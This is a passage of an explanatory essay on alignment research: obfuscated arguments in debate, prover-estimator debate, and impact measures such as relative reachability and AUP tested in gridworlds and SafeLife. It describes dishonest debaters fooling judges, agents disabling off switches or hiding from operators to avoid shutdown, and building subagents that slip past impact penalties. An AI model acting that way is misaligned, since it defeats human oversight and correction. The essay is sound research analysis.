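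The fourth objection came from the schemes' own supporters. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and at first they could fix each weakness they found. For instance, dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant, so they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. But they found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain an error that neither side can find.

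They use RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without revealing them. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any. The honest one reports that such a test shows it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest one claims there are no factors below some number X and none above it either.

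Both debaters know that at least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. The smaller factor is below 2^1024, so anyone who could always tell which half of a range contained it could find it by halving the range about 1,024 times. Cryptographers chose the number because nobody knows a practical way to factor it. However small the ranges become, the honest debater can only say that the one under discussion has a small chance of containing a factor.

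The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest side's proof is wrong, without knowing which. The judge then sees two long arguments, each said by the other side to contain an error. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that mistakes in the proof would be easy to find, while factors are hard to find. They met harder cases in physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, where the honest and dishonest arguments looked much alike.

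The honest arguments in those debates were long as well. Two of the trees had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a single small claim for the honest side to win. If an argument needs 60 such claims, each independently 99 percent certain, the conclusion is only about 55 percent certain. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something, but are much less often able to write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert relies on concepts and a trained sense of what works, which the written argument can't include.

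This changes the theoretical case for debate. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. For debaters as limited as real computers, the guarantee covers only the class MA, where a proof has to be short enough to check in a reasonable time using some random choices.

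Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is false. An honest debater who can only guess which one will find it in about one debate in a million. A developer who can run that many checks doesn't need debate, because one debater could write out the entire argument and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. Debate can still help people with arguments too large for them to check unaided, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

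Amplification depends on the same kind of tree as debate, and an incorrect subanswer that the model cannot recognize may make the final answer wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore described obfuscated arguments as a possible quantitative limit on both schemes. In 2021 Christiano still thought the trees could be arbitrarily larger than what the human overseer could check, though the model's abilities would limit their size.

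### The 2025 reply: prover-estimator debate

The most developed answer comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version of debate, the honest side no longer has to find the false step. One debater, Alice, answers a question and breaks her answer into a few subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true and which combinations are likely. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim for a fixed number of rounds, until a person can judge what remains.

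If Alice says correctly whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, she gains in proportion to his error, and if she is wrong, she loses in proportion to it. At the end, the error is the gap between Bob's estimate and the person's verdict. Before that, it is the gap between Bob's earlier estimate for a claim and the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 90 percent likely to be true and that exactly one of them is false. Alice picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low. Measured against the truth, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains

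0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A flaw that Alice cannot locate does not help her, though it would probably have won her the argument in the original form of debate.

The guarantees depend on how sensitive an argument is to mistakes, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρε. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies support. To overturn that majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. Choosing that quarter at random would give each favourable study a 25 percent chance of being discredited and would certainly overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

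They prove two results for a debate of *d* rounds. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has. Bob also has a strategy against any Alice that limits her average payoff to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 80 percent of the time would therefore get about 80 percent of it. So if training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice will answer almost every question correctly.

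The main assumption is that an argument with a low ρ exists and that Alice can find it. She must also be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly, which excludes knowledge like the translator's, where there is no chain of reasons to give. Bob needs roughly the same abilities as Alice, and the person at the end has to judge the small claims correctly. Each round must also have few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten.

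Even then, the proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training would have to find the strategy by other means. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the payoff in any one debate may be misleading. The June 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of sensitivity to mistakes, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

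Long chains of reasoning are still the problem. Suppose an argument has *q* steps and needs all of them. If one step at a random position is false, each step has a 1/*q* chance of being the false one, and the error certainly ruins the conclusion, so ρ equals *q*. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. With five rounds of ten subclaims, that means about 1,000 debates for an argument like the one about the drug and about 100,000 for a chain in which every step matters. The new method therefore has no advantage for chains over picking subclaims at random, which would also take about 100,000 debates.

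In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for the Alignment Forum, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say they do not know whether most questions have stable arguments, meaning ones with low sensitivity. They report a proof that such arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But a judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, and it is unclear how well people can tell.

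Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She doubted that the method solved the examples from 2020. She said that rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated had always been a way to avoid being fooled, and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, asked why the result did not deserve more weight, since it confines the problem to honest arguments that the method wrongly rejects. Irving agreed with Barnes and added that most later experiments on such schemes had been too weak to detect the problem.

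Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a sturdier argument. The second was that someone might design a debate that reveals whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw if there had been one. The proof about the primality test differs from the claim about factors in this respect, because a mathematician can quickly see whether a proposed step in the proof is sound.

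Prover-estimator debate has been tried in training at least once, with poor results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) on questions about long passages. The model in Bob's role did not become reliably better at estimating probabilities, and the one in Alice's role hardly changed. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, and they say their results do not refute the method. Their debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the trial did not test obfuscation. A model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts is also too weak to show how the method would work with a capable one.

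The objection defeated one version of the original hope, that people could trust an argument of almost any size as long as each step was simple. The remaining claim covers only arguments that are small enough or sturdy enough, and nobody knows how many important questions have one. Researchers treat obfuscated arguments as an open problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, includes a solution to them among the things that debate still needs, and the UK AI Security Institute made gaps of this kind part of its research agenda.

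### Why Christiano changed direction

Christiano described his change of direction in forum comments after publishing *My research methodology* in March 2021. Shah had asked what made a failure story convincing enough for Christiano to look for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats such a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and that amplification had probably always had plausible failure stories. He might have been most optimistic while writing an early version of the proposal, but by the time he finished it he could already describe a way for it to fail.

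Until mid-2017, he still thought that something like amplification might work without many large changes. By early 2018 he had concluded that it needed more fundamental additions. The puzzle experiment appeared later that year, so its results cannot have caused his doubts. He said the delay was partly because he had moved into applied work in 2016 and was spending less time on theory. He had also been unsure what a system would have to do to be safe in the worst case. He thought the limit on the size of trees should have been obvious in advance, but there had been too many possible faults to give each one proper attention.

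He also denied that he was returning to theory because he had come to believe the algorithms were not ready. Asked around the same time whether anyone was still pursuing amplification, he called it a plausible way to train very capable systems but said that nobody had worked it out in full and every version had some defect. He described imitative generalization as a further step in the same line of work and said he was already looking for the hardest cases it could not handle.

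This is a retrospective account by the scheme's inventor, who had reason to present his work as continuous. But he admits that he missed things, and the account fits his worst-case standard. Someone with a less strict standard could see the same failures and continue. Christiano said that Irving had never been as worried about these problems, partly because Irving wanted a method that was good enough in practice. Irving was still working on debate in 2026.

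## How do impact measures work, and what did the experiments show?

Impact measures are meant to protect things the reward leaves out, such as a vase in a robot's path, by penalizing the agent for its effects. Every action has some effects, so the scheme depends on how the penalty counts them. Researchers first counted changes in the world, then losses in the agent's ability to reach other states, and finally changes in its ability to pursue other goals.

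### Counting changes in the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from a powerful AI system with a simple goal, such as filtering spam, which it could achieve by shutting down the internet. They propose that the system should maximize

U = u − μR,

where *u* measures success at the goal, *R* measures impact and μ sets how much impact counts. They put a ceiling on *u* so that the system cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

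To measure impact, the system compares two predictions of the future, one in which it was switched on and one in which it never was. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe each possible future by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest gap, over all combinations of values, between the probability of that combination with the system on and its probability with the system off. The individual variables need not matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no system could take over the world without disturbing many of them.

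Comparing probabilities also means that unpredictable accidents add little to *R*. For example, if the system serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to decide a close election, the effect is large but nobody could have predicted it.

One worry was that the penalty would forbid useful work. People might report and discuss anything the system visibly did, so perhaps no value of μ would allow it to help without a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested several ways around this. In one, two systems aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, with one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each plans as if the other were switched off, so each predicts that the laser will miss and have no impact, but together they deflect the asteroid.

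All of this was theoretical and had no experiments, but one idea was close to the later AUP. The system could take a large set of utility functions (numerical scores for how good an outcome is) and check that switching it on made little expected difference to any of them, instead of tracking physical variables.

### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the idea into something an agent could compute in a small simulated world. They ask which states of the world the agent can still get to. The reachability of state *y* from state *x*, written *R(x; y)*, is 1 if the agent is already there, falls as the journey takes more steps, and is 0 if the agent can never arrive. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

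d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is a baseline state, and the sum runs over all |*S*| states *y* in the set *S*. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus the penalty multiplied by a weight β.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. But that penalty reaches its maximum after a single irreversible act, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability in a puzzle where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box to the right, where it stays movable, or take a shorter route that pushes it down into a corner permanently. Neither push can be exactly undone, because even if the agent pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the opposite side of the box from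 where it started. With the simpler penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

The penalty reduces the agent's reward but doesn't forbid any action, so the agent can still do damage that its task requires. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and it will do so if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. It will walk around a vase instead of breaking it, because the detour takes only a few extra steps.

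### Counting changes in the ability to pursue goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each a reward function *Rᵢ* of its own. The agent never pursues them, but it estimates how well it could. *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the total future reward it could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The AUP penalty adds up the changes that an action makes, compared with doing nothing:

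Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total value the agent could obtain after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent then trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where *R* is the ordinary reward for the task and λ is the penalty weight. A designer who suspects that *R* leaves out a lot should choose a larger λ.

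Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and treat each route to its target as a single action. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 but cuts one auxiliary value from 10 to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20, so the scaled penalty is 0.3. A detour earns only 0.95 because it takes longer, but it hardly affects either goal and has a scaled penalty of 0.02. At a penalty weight of 0.67, the scores are

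shortcut: 1 − 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.80

detour: 0.95 − 0.67 × 0.02 = 0.94

and the agent takes the detour. At a weight of 0.1 the scores are 0.97 and 0.95, so it takes the shortcut. The choice flips where 1 − 0.3λ equals 0.95 − 0.02λ, which is near λ = 0.18.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues argue that seemingly unrelated goals often depend on the same things. A broken factory machine hampers every goal that requires it, including any the designer failed to write down. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue an arbitrary set of goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each state has its own auxiliary goal, which rewards the agent for reaching that state.

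Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. An agent that hides from its operators to avoid being switched off keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

### Three baselines

Each of these measures needs something to compare the present with, and the choice of baseline turned out to cause much of the trouble.

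| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes it did not cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent pays a penalty for cleaning up after itself |

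Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to an unrelated target. Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach many states that contained it, and this baseline penalizes the agent for that loss. With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under both relative reachability and AUP's measure. With either of the other baselines, it left the sushi on the belt.

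The inaction baseline fails in another test, where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. In most versions of the test, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

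Stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced, penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. After the rescue, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent has no reason to destroy it. But an immediate comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the agent can simulate doing nothing for a while from both the state after its action and the state after inaction, then compare the outcomes. This requires a model of how the world behaves.

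An inaction baseline also causes problems in driving, because a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent may conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

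By 2021 Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline. In an interview for Filan's podcast, AXRP, Krakovna described an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. Once the door is open, the baseline becomes a world where it stays open, with whatever wind or burglars may follow, so closing it counts as a deviation. The ordinary inaction baseline handles the door correctly, but in a system that runs for years it compares the present with an increasingly remote world. Krakovna thought every baseline proposed so far had some drawback and there might be no elegant answer. Some researchers still use the stepwise version. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalises each effect only once and does not penalise inaction.

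### The gridworld study

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five gridworlds, tiny worlds of squares in which the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. In each one the agent had to finish a task within 20 steps without a particular side effect:

- trapping a crate in a corner
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off switch that would otherwise stop the agent after two steps
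- rescuing a vase from a belt and then putting it back
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The experimenters also kept a score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. By default they used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes to learn the auxiliary values, then spent 2,000 episodes mostly choosing the best action it knew. The experimenters averaged its performance over 50 trials.

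This learning agent was model-free, meaning it learned by trial and error without a model of its world. Turner and colleagues also tested planning agents, which had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (planning) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
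| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, planning, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, planning, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, planning, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The table overstates the advantage of Turner and colleagues' method over relative reachability. They tested relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, but expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains, as their own method did. The results are therefore clearer evidence for those two choices than for using auxiliary goals instead of reachable states.

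The model-free agent failed on the off switch because its penalty compared each action with only one step of inaction. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.996, as in the study. Disabling the switch now lets the agent stay on for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. A comparison with being switched off would have given a penalty of 250. The planning agent avoided this error because it simulated several steps of inaction and found that they ended in shutdown.

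About five random goals were enough in the crate task, which surprised Turner and colleagues. If the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number before one resembled "avoid side effects". The result supports their view that most goals depend on the same things. But these worlds had only dozens of states, and the position of a single crate accounts for much of the difference between states, so losing the crate would affect almost any random goal. A vase accounts for much less of what could go wrong in a real house.

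The study also showed that too high a penalty weight (λ) can stop an agent from finishing its task. Reaching the target ended the episode, and after that the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1. The agent's net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. At a weight of 0.67 it still gained 0.33 by finishing, but above 1 it never finished.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife because they thought success in a few handmade levels might not carry over to anything else. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent moves around the grid, adding and removing cells, and earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for clearing red cells. Fragile green patterns often lie in its path, and damaging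 them does not change the reward. The experimenters score side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those in a copy of the level that ran without the agent.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. It reduced side effects somewhat in levels where nothing moved by itself. In levels with spawners, which create new cells at random, the agent tended to destroy the spawners to keep the level as it had been, a larger-scale version of the sushi problem.

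*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The gridworlds had dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions, which made learning random rewards for individual states infeasible. Instead, the agent took random actions for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this arbitrary goal, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The formula averaged over auxiliary goals and left out the scale, so the final weight of 0.1 is not comparable with the 0.67 of the earlier study.

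| Task | Side effects, relative to the same agent without a penalty | Reward, relative to the same agent without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Clearing red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The last row is the most impressive because simpler penalties do worst in levels that change by themselves. An agent penalized for any change from the starting state usually earned no reward there and wandered erratically. In two of the other tasks, the same penalty reduced side effects more than AUP did, but the agent also earned less reward. Nothing in those levels changed without the agent, so distance from the starting state was nearly the same as the hidden score.

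Turner and colleagues explain AUP's advantage in reward by the way it treats reversible actions. They prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back, in at most *k* steps each way, then the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. In SafeLife γ was 0.97. An action that the agent can undo in one step changes a goal's value by at most 1, and an irreversible one can change it by up to about 33. The agent could therefore push a crate aside at little cost, where the cruder penalty charged it in full.

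These figures depend a good deal on which levels the agent happened to get. When Turner and colleagues reran the easy task with many different settings, the default settings produced just over half of the unpenalized agent's side effects, rather than 28 percent, while earning 98 percent of its reward. In the main comparison, they also tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. The penalty still helped when every episode used a new level, but side effects generally rose as the number of levels increased.

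In the gridworld study, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife a single goal worked well, and four or eight did worse. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. The result leaves some doubt about why the method worked, since the original argument relied on preserving the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

### What the toy worlds supplied

In all these experiments, "do nothing" was one of the actions the agent could choose. Krakovna said in 2021 that inaction is usually well defined in toy environments but not in the real world, and that this might be an obstacle to using such measures there. For example, a program that manages someone's correspondence affects people when it leaves letters unanswered. Krakovna's team and the planning agents in the 2019 study had also used a perfect simulator to predict the effects of inaction.

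The gridworld agents could observe the complete state of their world, and the designers had already decided what counted as a state. If a state of a real room included the position of every air molecule, an agent could never return to an earlier state, and all its actions would look equally irreversible. Krakovna hoped that a trained network's internal features, such as whether a vase is green or red, could supply a coarser description, but had not tried it. Language-model agents face a further problem because they see only part of their surroundings. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) models them as choosing an action, receiving an observation, and never seeing the full state.

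Small worlds also made the value functions learnable. Exact relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states, so a world with a thousand states needs a million numbers. Krakovna and colleagues called it intractable beyond gridworlds. AUP needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal, but the agent still has to learn how well it could pursue goals it never pursues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents by replacing the value functions with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models.

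The experimenters also had the advantage of a hidden score that measured whether the agent had behaved well. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for each measure in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score. Turner and colleagues used a harder test in SafeLife, tuning their settings on the easiest task and reusing them on the others. A designer whose reward omits something important has no such score. The usual advice is to start with a very high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned in 2017 that a designer might lower the weight a million times without result and then jump past the safe range on the next step. Krakovna found a broad range of workable weights in the box puzzle but did not know whether more complex environments would have one. As of that interview, SafeLife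 was the most complex environment Krakovna knew of in which anyone had tested an impact measure. Krakovna thought the natural next experiment was a simulated room with some vases in it.

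## Why did researchers stop working on impact measures?

Turner worked on impact measures from spring 2018 to June 2022, and Krakovna seems to have left the subject around the same time. Several technical problems were still open, but nobody had shown that any of them made the approach unworkable. Turner later wrote that AI had developed differently from how he had imagined. This change explains why few researchers have returned to impact measures better than why he stopped. His explanation also addresses only part of the original problem, because AI agents still do things nobody asked for.

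In 2019, while still working on impact measures, Turner asked other researchers for their best reasons for pessimism. He thought that measuring impact might be too hard or that even a complete solution might not be worth much, and the replies covered both possibilities. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) later examined the technical difficulties in detail.

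### Which effects belong to the task?

A penalty on change makes sense because people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so a robot that leaves a room as it found it will usually leave it as somebody wants it. Lindner and colleagues describe the penalty as a coarse substitute for a full list of things not to disturb. But choosing a baseline to measure change against requires some of the same judgments that the designer hoped to avoid.

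In the driving example, measuring impact from the moment the system takes over from a human driver does not make inaction safe, because the car is already on the road. An expert could write a safe default policy for such cases, but this takes time, isn't always feasible, and requires the expert to know what safe behaviour is. Lindner and colleagues thought researchers would have to solve this problem before anyone could use impact measures for tasks that need continuous control.

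The baseline also determines whether an agent undoes its own work. With the ordinary inaction baseline, an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. With the stepwise baseline, an agent that opens its front door to go to the shops has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues explain that opening the door was only a means of getting to the shops, whereas an unbroken vase was the goal of the rescue. The agent should undo the means and leave the goal in place, but neither baseline distinguishes between them.

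In 2020, Krakovna and others proposed keeping the ordinary inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete. An agent that keeps receiving reward while the vase is off the belt has a reason to leave it there. Lindner and colleagues saw three drawbacks. A reward large enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back might also lead it to ignore harm in the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state. And an agent rewarded for as long as the task stays complete has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

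They suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would not undo the effects of reaching the goal, such as the vase staying whole, but could reverse anything else. This might work where the goal is a single state and someone can supply the graph. They had no equivalent for tasks where the agent earns rewards along the way, such as running a factory.

Delayed effects pose a related difficulty. To detect them, Turner's planning agents simulated doing nothing after each action. An agent that can jump would then predict a bad landing every time, because in the simulation it does nothing to prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues proposed simulating what the agent would really do next, but the penalty would then depend on the agent's behaviour, which training is still changing in response to the penalty.

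### Small causes and large effects

In the real world, almost any action eventually changes a great deal. Taking a different route to work may change who meets whom, and so which children are born. A computer's waste heat shifts the air around it and, in time, the weather. An impact measure that counts all these effects gives every action a huge score, so it barely distinguishes careful actions from careless ones.

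A small calculation shows why adjusting the penalty weight cannot fix this. Suppose a shortcut past a vase earns 1 and breaks it, a detour earns 0.95 and spares it, and doing nothing earns 0. Because both routes disturb the weather, their penalties are 1.00 and 0.98. With a penalty weight λ, the scores are

shortcut: 1 − 1.00λ

detour: 0.95 − 0.98λ

doing nothing: 0.

The agent prefers the detour to the shortcut only if the weight λ is above 2.5, and prefers it to doing nothing only if λ is below about 0.97. No λ meets both conditions, so the agent never takes the detour. It takes the shortcut and breaks the vase when λ is low, and does nothing when λ is high.

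According to Lindner and colleagues, the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more of the consequences of their actions. Describing the world more coarsely helps only a little, because a change in the weather is visible even in a coarse description. They thought the problem mattered less when only unusual actions had such effects. A robot can still be useful if the measure stops it from firing a weapon, but not if the measure stops it from moving.

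Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities would largely ignore effects that nobody could foresee. Lindner and colleagues considered the comparison promising but knew of no one who had turned it into a working method. A participant in Turner's 2019 discussion worried that an agent that isn't penalized for unforeseeable effects might deliberately use them to achieve its goal. Limiting the agent's ability to predict would prevent that but would also make it less useful.

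The same participant's better reply was to protect options instead of exact states. The arrangement of air molecules differs in every possible future, but in each one, someone who wants an intact vase is better off if the agent has not broken it. AUP and similar measures can use this fact if their auxiliary goals concern vases and not air molecules.

### Can a measure do without human values?

Impact measures were appealing partly because designers would not have to teach a system everything people care about. Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that it would be hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the system do useful work. He thought existing proposals aimed at the first two goals and usually contained little discussion of the third.

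Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It receives a reward for each unit it produces and a penalty of λ for each kilogram of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each produce 100 units, but one releases 10 kilograms of toxic waste and the other 50 kilograms of oxygen. The scores are 100 − 10λ and 100 − 50λ, so for any positive λ the system never chooses the harmless reaction. It chooses the toxic one when λ is below 10 and shuts the plant down when λ is above 10. A measure of this kind would also discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because it penalizes good changes as well as bad ones.

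If the designer instead scores each effect by how good or bad it is, the scores have to cover situations that nobody anticipated, and a mistake in them is just another badly specified reward. Several people in the 2019 discussion made versions of this point. One suspected that an impact measure would need a description of the world close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Anyone who had obtained that description from people could train the system on their values directly and would not need the measure. Another thought impact measures would probably be part of implementing a solution to alignment, but that studying them separately did not bring the solution any closer.

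The first of two reasonable replies is that a measure can draw on human values without a complete account of them. Lindner and colleagues mention a method by Shah and others that learns what people care about from the state the agent finds the world in. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, for instance, people have probably been walking around it. The measure only needs to be easier to specify than human values as a whole, and a broad sample of things people want might be enough.

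The second reply is to settle for preventing catastrophes. AUP might do this even if it misses ordinary damage, because a system that takes over the world changes almost everyone's ability to do anything. But a participant in the discussion pointed out that a system that is safe only from catastrophes is unsuitable for everyday work, such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve it for tasks important enough to justify the damage it might still do.

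These objections undermine the idea that a simple formula could replace knowledge of what people value, but they do not refute impact measures in general.

### Acting through a second agent

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, described another way around the penalty, now known as the subagent problem. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent might build a second one and let that one do the damage.

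Suppose the first agent could score 10 on some auxiliary goal if it did nothing. If it built a powerful helper that obeyed its orders, it might be able to score 50, and the penalty would be 40. But it could design the helper to pursue only the main task and to obstruct the first agent just enough to keep that score at 10. The penalty would then be zero, however powerful the helper was. Under the stepwise baseline, the first agent is also not penalized for what the helper does later, because the helper would do it whether or not the first agent acted again.

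A designer could count the helper's abilities as well, but the measure would then need a way to identify a helper, which might be a program on a rented server or a person the agent has hired. Turner's gridworlds could not reveal this problem because agents there could only move or wait.

### Worlds the agent cannot see

More recently, Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that existing impact measures suit only relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. These measures compare states of the world, but an agent working on the internet or in a company sees only a small part of the state. If it deletes a file, for example, it may not be able to find out whether other copies exist.

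Osogami recommends looking at sequences of actions instead. Developers know in advance which actions an agent can take, and the agent can always observe which ones it takes. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length are very safe, a regulator might allow slightly longer ones before a person has to step in. This avoids measuring the world, but it treats an hour of harmless searching and an hour of moving money much the same unless one is closer to behaviour known to be safe.

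Osogami notes that little research has been done on impact measures for agents with partial information, so the objection identifies a gap that further research might fill. But it weakens the old gridworld experiments as evidence about present-day agents, because the gridworld agents could observe their whole environment.

### What Turner and Krakovna said

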